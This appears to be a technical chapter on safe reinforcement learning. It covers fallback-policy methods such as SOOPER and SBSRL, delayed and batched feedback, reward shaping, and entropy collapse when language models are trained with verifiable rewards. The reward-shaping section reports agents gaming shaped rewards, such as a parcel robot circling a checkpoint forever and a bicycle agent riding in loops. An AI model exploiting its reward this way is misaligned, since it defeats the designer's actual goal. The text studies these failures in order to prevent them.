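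The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty λσ at every predicted step, where σ measures the model's uncertainty at that step. In practice, SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict the next state and uses their disagreement as σ. An estimate of 4.2 might consist of a predicted cost of 3 and a penalty of 1.2. If new data halve the penalty, the estimate falls to 3.6, the total is 9.6, and the agent may take an action it previously had to avoid.

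The rule keeps expected cost within the budget because the agent takes its own action only when following the fallback afterwards would still keep the expected total below 10. As with any limit on expected cost, a single episode can still exceed the budget.

#### Practising in the learned model

The agent trains mostly on simulated runs in its learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without doing harm. If the rule would trigger the fallback, the simulated run ends at that point, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would have earned from then on.

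Suppose a risky shortcut earns 3 before the switch, and the fallback would earn another 4. If the simulated run ends at the switch and counts the fallback's 4, the shortcut is worth 7, and the agent learns to take a different route that earns 10 without a switch. If the simulated run continued past the switch, the shortcut might earn 12 in the model. The agent would then keep trying the shortcut, but in reality the fallback would keep taking over and the total would be 7. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, costs stayed high on a pole-balancing task and in a simulated race car. With the early endings, the agent needed the fallback less and less.

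The final reward also distinguishes SOOPER from SAILR. With SAILR's fixed reward of −1, the shortcut would be worth only 2, so the agent would prefer a safe route that earns 5. The fixed reward makes sense for SAILR because its finished policy has to work without the fallback. SOOPER keeps its fallback after training, so it can count the reward the fallback earns.

During practice, the agent also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. These states may lead to more reward, and even when they don't, data from them shrink the uncertainty penalty, so the rule allows more actions afterwards. SafeOpt similarly tests settings at the edge of its safe set so that it can try more settings later. In the pole-balancing task, a very small bonus increased regret because the agent explored too little, and a very large one did so because it explored too much.

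#### What the proofs promise

Wendl and colleagues prove two results, each of which holds with high probability. The expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and the regret over N episodes is at most of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the system. If Γ grows only logarithmically, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. If Γ grows as fast as N^(1/7), the bound is linear in N and promises nothing. The guarantees for earlier methods such as SAILR covered only the final policy, so those agents could earn very little while they learned.

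The proofs assume the same kind of prior knowledge as SafeOpt, including a bound on how jagged the system's behavior can be. They also require a very large λ. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 per step and intervals of two standard deviations, the formula gives a λ of about 6,000. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would then add 6 to the predicted cost, more than half the budget in the example. In the experiments, the designer chooses λ. Higher values kept costs within the limit more reliably but earned less reward.

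#### Simulations and a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and navigation in Safety Gym. They trained each fallback with slightly wrong physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then let the agent learn in the correct version. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did so. The other methods were SAILR, CRPO and a Lagrangian method, all of which started from the same policy. Each cost was an average over 128 runs, so we can learn little about the worst single run from these results or from the proof.

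SOOPER also worked when the agent saw the pole only through small grayscale images, and when the fallback came from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator. Another test replaced the training method with CRPO but kept the switching rule. Training stayed safe, but the agent learned more slowly and earned a lower final reward. It therefore seems that the switching rule keeps training safe and the early endings speed up learning.

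The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled car, which received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of its simulator-trained fallback, and the average cost stayed within the limit. SOOPER also worked with a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of driving. The cost of hitting a tyre rose with the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added much less than a crash, and the car could touch tyres and still stay within the limit.

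### Screening policies before the run

An agent can also check a whole policy before an episode instead of checking each action during it. It then needs a safe policy only as a starting point.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned model in this way. It is pessimistic about whether a policy meets the safety limits and optimistic about what else the agent might find. It first explores without regard to reward, to enlarge the set of policies it can certify as safe, and then looks for the best one. With high probability, it stays safe and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. But during the first phase, the agent may earn little reward and learn about things its task doesn't require.

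*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate phase. Its method, SBSRL, draws several models of the system that fit the agent's knowledge so far, and accepts a policy only if it meets the cost limit in all of them, with a small margin. If the limit is 15 and five models predict costs of 6, 8, 9, 11 and 16, SBSRL rejects the policy because of the fifth model, even though the average is only 10.

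To make the agent explore, SBSRL also requires every policy to visit states whose uncertainty adds up to at least a set threshold. If the policy with the highest expected reward already meets this requirement, the agent uses it and explores without losing any expected reward. If no safe policy can meet the requirement any longer, the agent has little left to learn, so it stops exploring and keeps the best safe policy.

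The proof of safety requires sampling enough models that at least one is close to the truth everywhere. For four state variables, a norm bound of 2 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a minimum of 8,900 models. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in small simulations and five neural networks in larger ones, and they state that the proofs don't cover the neural-network version.

In experiments on a pendulum task and a pole-balancing task, SBSRL, which checks all the models, stayed within the limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe did with an exploration phase of three or five episodes. The neural-network version stayed within the limit on five larger tasks and earned more reward than SOOPER. In 75 episodes on the real race car, it improved on its starting policy and stayed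 within the limit, while the version that averaged the networks' cost predictions had higher costs.

| Method | Role of the trusted policy | How the agent explores | Reward guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAILR | Takes over when an action is too risky | However the learning algorithm does | Final policy |
| SOOPER | Takes over when the cost budget would run out | Bonus for uncertain states | Every episode |
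| ActSafe | Starting point for a growing safe set | Separate phase that ignores reward | Final policy |
| SBSRL | Starting point for a growing safe set | Minimum uncertainty in each episode | Final policy |

Overlapping teams at ETH Zurich developed ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL and ran these comparisons. Sauté's results did not hold up when other researchers tested it, so the ranking of these three methods needs an independent check too.

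Like SafeOpt, SBSRL may never find the best policy if it lies beyond a gap in the safe region.

### How a fallback can fail

#### It is unsafe in unfamiliar states

A fallback policy that is safe from the usual starting point may be dangerous in the places an exploring agent reaches. SOOPER therefore estimates the fallback's cost from the current state and adds a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty helps only if the networks' estimates differ, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same error, which keeps the penalty small. Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred 6. If the estimated remaining cost is 3.5, the agent keeps exploring, but if the true remaining cost is 8, the total reaches about 14.

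Wendl and colleagues tested some of these risks. SOOPER still met the limit on every task when they disturbed the agent's actions by up to a quarter of the maximum, although they had trained the fallbacks without any disturbance. It also worked with three fallbacks of varying caution. But the researchers made all three cautious enough for the mismatch that the agent would face, so these tests don't show what happens with an unsafe fallback. If the agent would exceed the limit by following the fallback from the start, switching to it won't prevent a violation.

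#### It takes over too late

The braking robot shows how small errors can make a filter fail. If the floor is wet and the brakes work only half as well as the filter was designed for, the robot needs 2 metres to stop instead of 1. The filter still applies the brakes only about a metre from the wall, so the robot hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second. On a dry floor, a 0.1-second delay before the brakes respond is enough to cause a crash at 0.9 metres per second.

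A designer can assume the worst brakes and the longest delay, but the robot must then approach every wall more slowly than it usually needs to. The race car also had delays in its controls and position measurements. Vignola and colleagues gave their agent the last five measurements instead of only the latest, so that it could allow for the delay.

#### It takes over so often that the agent learns little

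A safe shortcut may look dangerous only because the agent has no data about it. If the fallback takes over each time before the agent reaches it, the agent stays at a local optimum, like the pessimistic robot in the corridor.

SOOPER's regret bound rules this out in the long run, but only under strong assumptions. The fallback has to be at least as safe as the best policy in every state, because otherwise the rule might interrupt the best policy even with a perfect model. The fallback must also act partly at random, so that it sometimes takes the actions the best policy would take and the agent learns about them. The regret bound contains the factor

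$$e^{D^2/(2\sigma_a^2)}$$

where D is the width of the range of possible actions and σ_a is the size of the fallback's random variation. For actions between −1 and 1 and σ_a = 0.2, this is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The bound therefore doesn't show that the agent will find the shortcut within any realistic time, although the experiments suggest that it often learns much faster.

For SAILR, the final policy's value can fall short of the best policy's by up to

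$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P$$

plus the learning error, where P is the probability that the filter would interrupt the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent may lose 20 out of a possible 100 if the filter would interrupt the best policy in 10% of runs, and at 50% the bound is useless. SAILR can update its filter as data come in, but Wendl and colleagues object that it has no formal conditions under which the interruptions die out.

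Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, accept a tighter limit on what the agent can learn. Their agent trains only on data from a trusted policy that is assumed to stay in safe states. With a finite set of actions, the new policy chooses each one with probability proportional to

$$\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where π_b is the trusted policy, Q is the learned value of the action, and λ sets how closely the agent follows π_b. Suppose π_b takes three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and their values divided by λ are 0, 3 and 10. The new policy takes the second action 69% of the time, up from 10%, but it never takes the third, although that action is by far the best. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that staying within a safe subset of states may limit performance. The trusted policy therefore has to be varied enough to contain something better than its own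 average behavior.

A fallback that only stops the robot gives the agent even less to learn from. Wendl and colleagues made the goal in a navigation task harder to find by halving its size, then compared a braking fallback with one that already knew how to reach the larger goal. The agent with the braking fallback stayed within the cost limit but learned more slowly, even though its own policy started from the same training. Agents that learned their own policy from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes with either fallback.

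## What does fast feedback improve, and what can it make worse?

A fallback policy limits harm only if something triggers it in time, and an agent learns from a trial only once it sees the result. Faster feedback can help with both, but people use "rapid feedback" for four different things:

- The agent waits only a short time before it sees the outcome of an action.
- The agent receives rewards often during a task instead of only at the end.
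- The agent updates its policy often.
- The operators, or a monitoring program, notice harm quickly.

A system can update often even when feedback on its choices arrives slowly. For example, a podcast app might update its recommendations every night even though it takes two months to find out whether listeners stay with a show.

### Noticing harm

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a minute and a faulty update makes 2% of them harmful. If the operators notice and stop the agent after 10 minutes, it has made 200 harmful decisions. If they take a day, it has made 28,800. The total is the number of decisions per minute, times the share that are harmful, times the minutes until the operators stop it. Letting the updated policy make only 1% of the decisions on its first day would cut that day's total to 288.

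An alarm can also be too quick. Suppose 1% of decisions were already harmful before the update. An alarm that goes off at 20 harmful decisions in one minute would catch the fault within a few minutes, but it would also give about five false alarms a day. An alarm that goes off at 150 in ten minutes would almost never give a false alarm and would still catch nearly every fault of this size.

Some harm takes time to appear. If a lender's agent approves loans that people can't repay, and the first missed payments come after 30 days, checking every minute doesn't help. At the same rates, the agent makes 864,000 harmful decisions in that time. Quick detection also can't undo the first harmful decision, so it doesn't replace a safety filter where a single mistake is unacceptable.

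### Waiting for results

Delay costs reward as well, because the agent has to keep choosing while it waits. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much. If each arm's average reward stays the same over time, the regret after T rounds is at most

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T^{\text{no delay}} + \sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i]$$

where Δ_i is the gap between arm i and the best arm, and G_i is the largest number of results from arm i that the agent is waiting for at any one time. Suppose two arms differ by 0.1 and every result arrives 1,000 rounds late. The delay then adds at most 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to the regret, however long the agent runs. UCB1's guarantee for these arms after a million rounds is about 1,105, so the delay adds less than a tenth. Over 2,000 rounds the same delay is very costly, because the agent has no results at all for the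 first half.

The proof runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on stored results, with a separate queue for each arm. When the algorithm chooses an arm, it gets a result from that arm's queue. If the queue is empty, the agent keeps pulling that arm until a result arrives. The algorithm learns exactly as it would without delay, and the only waste is the extra pulls, which can't outnumber the results that have yet to arrive.

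This works only if the delay is unrelated to the outcome, so that one result from an arm is as good as another. If unhappy customers complain within a day and happy ones renew after a month, every new product looks bad at first.

The queue also fails if rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. For that case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm in turn, so that each copy gets its result before it chooses again. With a delay of 99 rounds, this takes 100 copies, each learning from only a hundredth of the data. If the regret of one copy grows like √T, the total regret is ten times what it would be without delay. The researchers believed that delay does multiply regret in such problems, but they had no lower bound to prove it for bandits.

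Later work found a smaller penalty for delay. Levy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, gives a regret bound of order √(KT) + √D, up to logarithmic factors, for K actions and delays that add up to D. With 100 actions and a delay of 99 rounds, the delay roughly doubles the bound instead of multiplying it by ten. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, proved a bound of order √(N + D) over N episodes for tasks with many steps, if the costs are random and the agent sees only the costs it incurs. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) splits the regret into the regret without delay and a term for how much the agent's predictions change while it waits for feedback, so delay adds little regret when those predictions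 barely change.

These bounds measure delay in decisions rather than days. With a 60-day wait for results, an agent that makes one decision a day has 60 results outstanding, while an agent that makes 1,000 a minute has 86.4 million.

Delay makes optimistic exploration more dangerous. The delayed version of UCB1 counts only results that have arrived, so a new action keeps the highest possible score until its first result comes in. With a delay of 1,000 rounds, the agent could take a harmful new action 1,000 times before learning anything about it. A designer can prevent this by limiting how many times the agent can take untested actions while it waits for results.

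### How often must the agent update?

Updating in batches is a form of delay, because the agent can't use a batch's results until the batch ends. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) uses this connection in a proof. This kind of delay matters in medicine, where doctors treat groups of patients at the same time and use the results to design the next stage of a trial.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, asked how many batches an agent needs. Their agent pulls two arms equally often in each batch and then tests whether one is clearly better. If so, it pulls only that arm from then on. If it still can't tell before the last batch, it commits to the arm with the higher average, since it could never use anything it learned in that batch. With the best batch sizes, the worst-case regret is as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

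| Batches | Regret over T rounds | Over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1,250 |
| One per round | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

The figure for two batches comes from balancing two losses. If the first batch has n rounds, the agent may lose on the order of n by trying both arms. It also can't reliably detect a gap smaller than about 1/√n, so it may commit to the wrong arm and lose about T/√n over the remaining rounds. The two losses are equal when n = T^(2/3), or 10,000 rounds out of a million.

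Each batch should be longer than the last, because the agent can detect a large gap between the arms' average rewards in a few rounds, and it loses little reward per round by playing the worse arm when the gap is small. With three equal batches, the agent would spend half of the first 333,000 rounds on the worse arm even if a few hundred rounds were enough to identify it.

In simulations with normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 rounds, a design with five well-sized batches beat UCB2, a variant of UCB1 that used about 50 batches. UCB2 usually did better in the other settings, except with heavy-tailed rewards. But if each batch of results takes six months, the batched design takes 1.5 years, while UCB2 could need 56 batches, or 28 years.

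Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended these results to any number of arms. The number of batches needed for the best worst-case rate grows only like log log T, where T is the number of rounds, so four or five batches are nearly enough for a million rounds. They also showed that choosing each batch's size based on earlier outcomes hardly helps.

An algorithm needs more updates, though still few, to match the logarithmic regret that UCB1 achieves on a fixed problem. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), dividing T rounds into B batches multiplies that regret by about T^(1/B). For a million rounds, the factor is 1,000 with two batches and 2.7 with 14. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) shows that two batches cannot match the best possible logarithmic regret.

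An agent in a stable environment can often update its policy rarely and lose little. It needs faster updates if it has only a short time to learn or if its options keep changing. Operators can still check for harm every minute even if the policy changes only once a month.

#### Committing too early

Rapid updates hurt when the agent commits to an action on too little data. Suppose two arms differ by 0.1 in average reward, and each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that commits to the better-looking arm after trying each 50 times picks the wrong one 31% of the time. After 500 trials of each, it picks the wrong one 5.7% of the time, and after 5,000, almost never.

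Frequent checks add to the risk, because each one is another chance for the agent to mistake luck for a real difference. If two arms are identical and the agent tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, it will wrongly find one about 14% of the time. Perchet and colleagues avoid this by using wider confidence intervals when there is little data.

Frequent updates are much safer for an agent that returns to arms it has rarely tried, as UCB1 does, than for a greedy agent or a policy gradient method with a large learning rate.

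### Rewards along the way

In a long task with a single reward at the end, an agent may get no feedback for hundreds of steps. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a technique called reward shaping. It can speed up learning a great deal, but it can also change which policy is best.

Suppose the parcel robot needs three moves to reach the office, where it earns 1, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for entering a checkpoint in the corridor on the first move. With γ = 0.9, delivering the parcel is now worth 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.11. But the robot can also go back to the loading bay and enter the checkpoint again, collecting the bonus on every second move. That is worth

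$$0.3\,(1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.3}{1-0.81} \approx 1.58$$

so the robot circles forever and never delivers anything. Better exploration wouldn't help, because circling really is the best policy for the reward the designer wrote.

With a bonus of 0.1, delivering is worth 0.91 and circling only 0.53, but the robot can still get stuck in a local optimum that the bonus created. If it finds the checkpoint before it has ever reached the office, circling looks better than anything else it has tried, and a greedy robot keeps circling.

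In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the rewards repeatedly.

#### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and found one that is safe to use. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

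$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The robot gains by moving to a state with higher potential but pays when it moves back. If the checkpoint has potential 0.3 and the loading bay 0, entering the checkpoint brings 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and returning costs 0.3. After discounting, the round trip is worth 0.27 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.

This cancelling happens on every path. Over an episode of n steps, the added rewards sum to

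$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the final state has potential 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward may make a worse policy look best, apart from rescaling the original reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

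A good potential can let the agent judge an action after a single step instead of waiting for later rewards. If Φ(s) is the value of s under the best policy, the shaped reward averages 0 for the best action and less than 0 for every worse one. Designers don't know these values, but the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed may give a fair estimate.

A badly chosen potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it harder to find. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these added rewards makes the same updates as an agent that doesn't get them but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. If the yard's potential is far too low, a greedy robot may go there once and never return.

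### Quick substitutes for slow goals

Sometimes the goal takes months to measure, so designers reward a faster signal, called a proxy. Suppose that out of 1,000 people who see a recommendation for podcast A, 100 click and start listening, and each listens on 2 days over the next two months. For podcast B, 60 click and start listening, but each listens on 10 days. A gets more clicks, but B leads to 600 days of listening, compared with 200 for A. An agent that learns from clicks soon settles on A, and more click data only reinforces that choice. Its regret on the real goal therefore grows linearly, however fast its feedback arrives.

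Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, studied this problem at Spotify, where the goal was to increase the number of days people listened to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. Their method uses early results without treating them as the goal. A model learns from the records of older shows how listening in the first days relates to later listening. It then predicts each new show's 60-day total, with a margin of uncertainty, and updates the prediction every day. Thompson sampling uses these predictions and their uncertainty to choose what to recommend, so a show with a weak first week is still recommended sometimes.

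How much this helps depends on how informative the early data are about a show's long-term average. The bound on regret is e^(−I) times the bound for waiting the full 60 days, where I is the information the early data carry about that average. For a single, normally distributed early signal with correlation ρ to the average, the factor is √(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.8 cuts the bound by 40%, but one of 0.3 cuts it by only about 5%.

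In simulations with real listening data from 200 shows, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with one that waited 60 days for each result and one that learned only from whether listeners returned on the second day. Only the second-day method's regret kept growing roughly linearly. The waiting method did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. The new method was only slightly worse than an imaginary agent that saw all 60 days at once.

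When a new show replaced the oldest one every day, waiting for results no longer helped, because shows left the list about as soon as their results came in. The waiting method did no better than the second-day proxy, and the new method had less than half the regret of either. The new method's advantage came from what it had learned from older shows. Without that information, it did about as badly as the waiting method in the test with a fixed list.

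Spotify then ran a two-month randomised test involving hundreds of millions of users. Both groups received recommendations ranked by predicted long-term listening, but only one group's model used results less than 60 days old. The improvements per recommendation shown were:

| | Recently released shows | All shows on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| People who started listening | Nearly 30% more | Slightly fewer |
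| Days of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | 7% more |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | Over 10% more |

The gains were largest for new shows, which makes sense because the old model had no results for them. Across the whole shelf, long-term listening rose while the number of people starting a show fell slightly, so a company measuring only first listens would have wrongly concluded that the new system was worse.

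The test is strong evidence for using partial results, but it provides little evidence about exploration, because neither version deliberately tried uncertain shows. It also didn't compare the new model directly with one that maximised first listens. Sixty days of listening is a proxy for whether people are glad they found a show, which the test didn't measure.

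## Why do language models stop exploring during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by trial and error on mathematics and programming tasks. A program checks each answer by comparing it with the known result or running the code against tests. Although this feedback is fast and exact, the model often settles early on a narrow set of solutions and then learns little more.

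The language model is the policy. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An episode ends with a complete answer, which receives a reward of 1 if a checking program accepts it and 0 otherwise. The standard methods have no separate rule for exploring. The model explores only because it draws each token at random from its own probabilities, so it stops exploring when those probabilities approach 0 or 1.

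### Learning from a group of answers

A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token in answer i gets the advantage A_i. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in eight is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer gets +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are right, each right answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

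If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. The same happens if all eight are right. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the probability of such a group as (1 − p)^g + p^g, for g independent answers that are each right with probability p:

| Success rate | Groups without a signal, 8 answers | Groups without a signal, 32 answers |
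|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 95% | 66% | 19% |

If GRPO samples eight answers per problem and the model's success rate is below 8.3%, more than half of the groups contain no correct answer and are useless for training. Doubling the group size roughly halves this threshold, so larger groups help with problems the model solves one time in fifty but not with those it solves one time in a million. GRPO therefore learns least from the problems where the model most needs a new approach. Random exploration fails in a similar way when a long chain of steps has a single reward at the end.

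### How entropy collapses

Suppose a model solves an equation by factoring in 50% of its attempts, completes the square in 10%, and gets the answer wrong in the other 40%. Both methods are correct, so they have the same advantage, 0.4. But a softmax policy gradient multiplies each method's advantage by its probability, so factoring gets a push of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and completing the square gets 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If training takes small steps along the exact gradient, then by the time the model gets only 1% of attempts wrong, it completes the square in about 3% of them, down from 10%.

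The model is now much better at this equation. But it uses the same weights for every problem, so it may also have become less likely to complete the square on an equation where factoring doesn't work.

The same process repeats across thousands of problems:

1. The model mostly samples tokens that it already considers likely.
2. The correct answers therefore consist mostly of likely tokens, and reinforcing them makes those tokens even more likely.
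3. Later groups contain fewer alternatives, so good alternatives also get less reinforcement.
4. The success rate on each problem drifts towards 0 or 1, and more groups have no signal.

For a language model, policy entropy usually means the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over all the tokens in its answers. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked it while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Entropy started at about 0.25, roughly the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93% and 7%. It fell sharply within 50 training steps and was soon almost zero.

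Xu and colleagues also estimated how each token's update changes entropy. To a first approximation, reinforcing a token lowers entropy H if the token's probability is above e^(−H) and raises entropy if the probability is below it. At H = 0.25, this threshold is 78%. Penalising a token has the opposite effect. In the early steps, the updates that lower entropy far outweighed those that raise it.

This calculation assumes that each token's probability has its own parameter, which isn't true of a neural network, but a closely related formula from a 2025 paper by Cui and colleagues has passed a test. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems using six RLVR methods. They compared the formula's predictions with the actual change in entropy between 44 pairs of successive checkpoints. The formula predicted the direction correctly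 42 times, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

The formula shows which updates reduce entropy, but researchers still disagree about why those updates dominate. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including updates on old data and the model becoming confident too early at a few decisive points in an answer. Old data can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues saw the same collapse when they updated the model only once per batch.

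#### Trading entropy for performance

Cui and colleagues also found that performance R rises in a predictable way as entropy H falls. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, give the relation as

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where a and b are constants. Performance can't exceed b − a, which it reaches when the entropy runs out. With the invented values a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, performance is 0.24 at H = 0.5, 0.46 at H = 0.1 and 0.50 at H = 0. So 84% of the possible gain comes before entropy drops to 0.1.

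According to a bound by Shen (2025), cited in the same paper, the length of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy (2H) when there is no entropy control. At an entropy of 0.01, the length is at most 0.02, so learning almost stops.

Entropy and performance are correlated, but that doesn't show that a model with more entropy would perform better. Yu and colleagues' results show that methods with similar entropy can perform quite differently.

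### Too much imitation beforehand

Before RLVR, developers usually train a model to imitate worked solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They often pick the version that solves the most problems on its first attempt. Aphale and Liu found that this can be the worst choice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for up to 5.8 passes through the data (epochs), then trained each version with 400 steps of GRPO. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column is the highest chance during GRPO that at least one of ten answers was right:

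| Epochs of imitation | Entropy before GRPO | First-attempt success before GRPO | Peak success within ten attempts during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

In one run of the version with 5.8 epochs, first-attempt success dropped to 2% by step 200. At that rate, 85% of groups have no signal, which helps explain why the model recovered only partly. The lack of signal explains the initial drop less well, because at a success rate of 18.7% only about a fifth of groups have none.

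The size of the effect is also uncertain. The peaks come from 20 answers to each of 40 problems. When Aphale and Liu tested the models after training with 128 answers per problem, the gap between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs was only 4.4 percentage points (59.7% against 55.3%). All five versions were also less likely to solve a problem within ten attempts than they had been before GRPO. Extra imitation did little harm to DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with success rates of 35% to 41%. This fits the idea that a model gets stuck when its success rate is too low to provide a signal.

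### New solutions or more likely ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to use solutions it could already find. The main evidence is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is right. For a problem with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. If c out of n sampled answers are right, the standard estimate is

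$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 right answers out of 20, pass@10 is 76%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, it solves one problem 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. Its pass@1 is now 45%, but its pass@256 is only 61%.

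Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that RLVR often improved pass@1 over the base model (the model before RLVR) without improving pass@k at large k, and sometimes made pass@k at large k worse. They concluded that RLVR doesn't extend a model's reasoning beyond what the base model can already do.

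One reply was that training had been too short. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, trained for much longer. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the longer training produced lasting gains in the range of solvable problems on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but plateaus on others. The survey adds that conflicting findings often reflect how well the base model already suits the task.

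#### A different reading of the decline

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this means. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, and its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem can't raise its pass@256 there, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems.

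In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model got wrong in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Under GRPO, the model would learn nothing from these problems because subtracting the group average leaves every wrong answer with a reward of zero. The researchers' method skips this subtraction and gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, so the model moves away from its failed attempts.

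This is good evidence that the total can fall despite gains, but weaker evidence that the gains are new abilities. A model that fails a problem in all 256 attempts could have a success rate of up to 1.2% on it, at 95% confidence, so training may have made a rare solution common.

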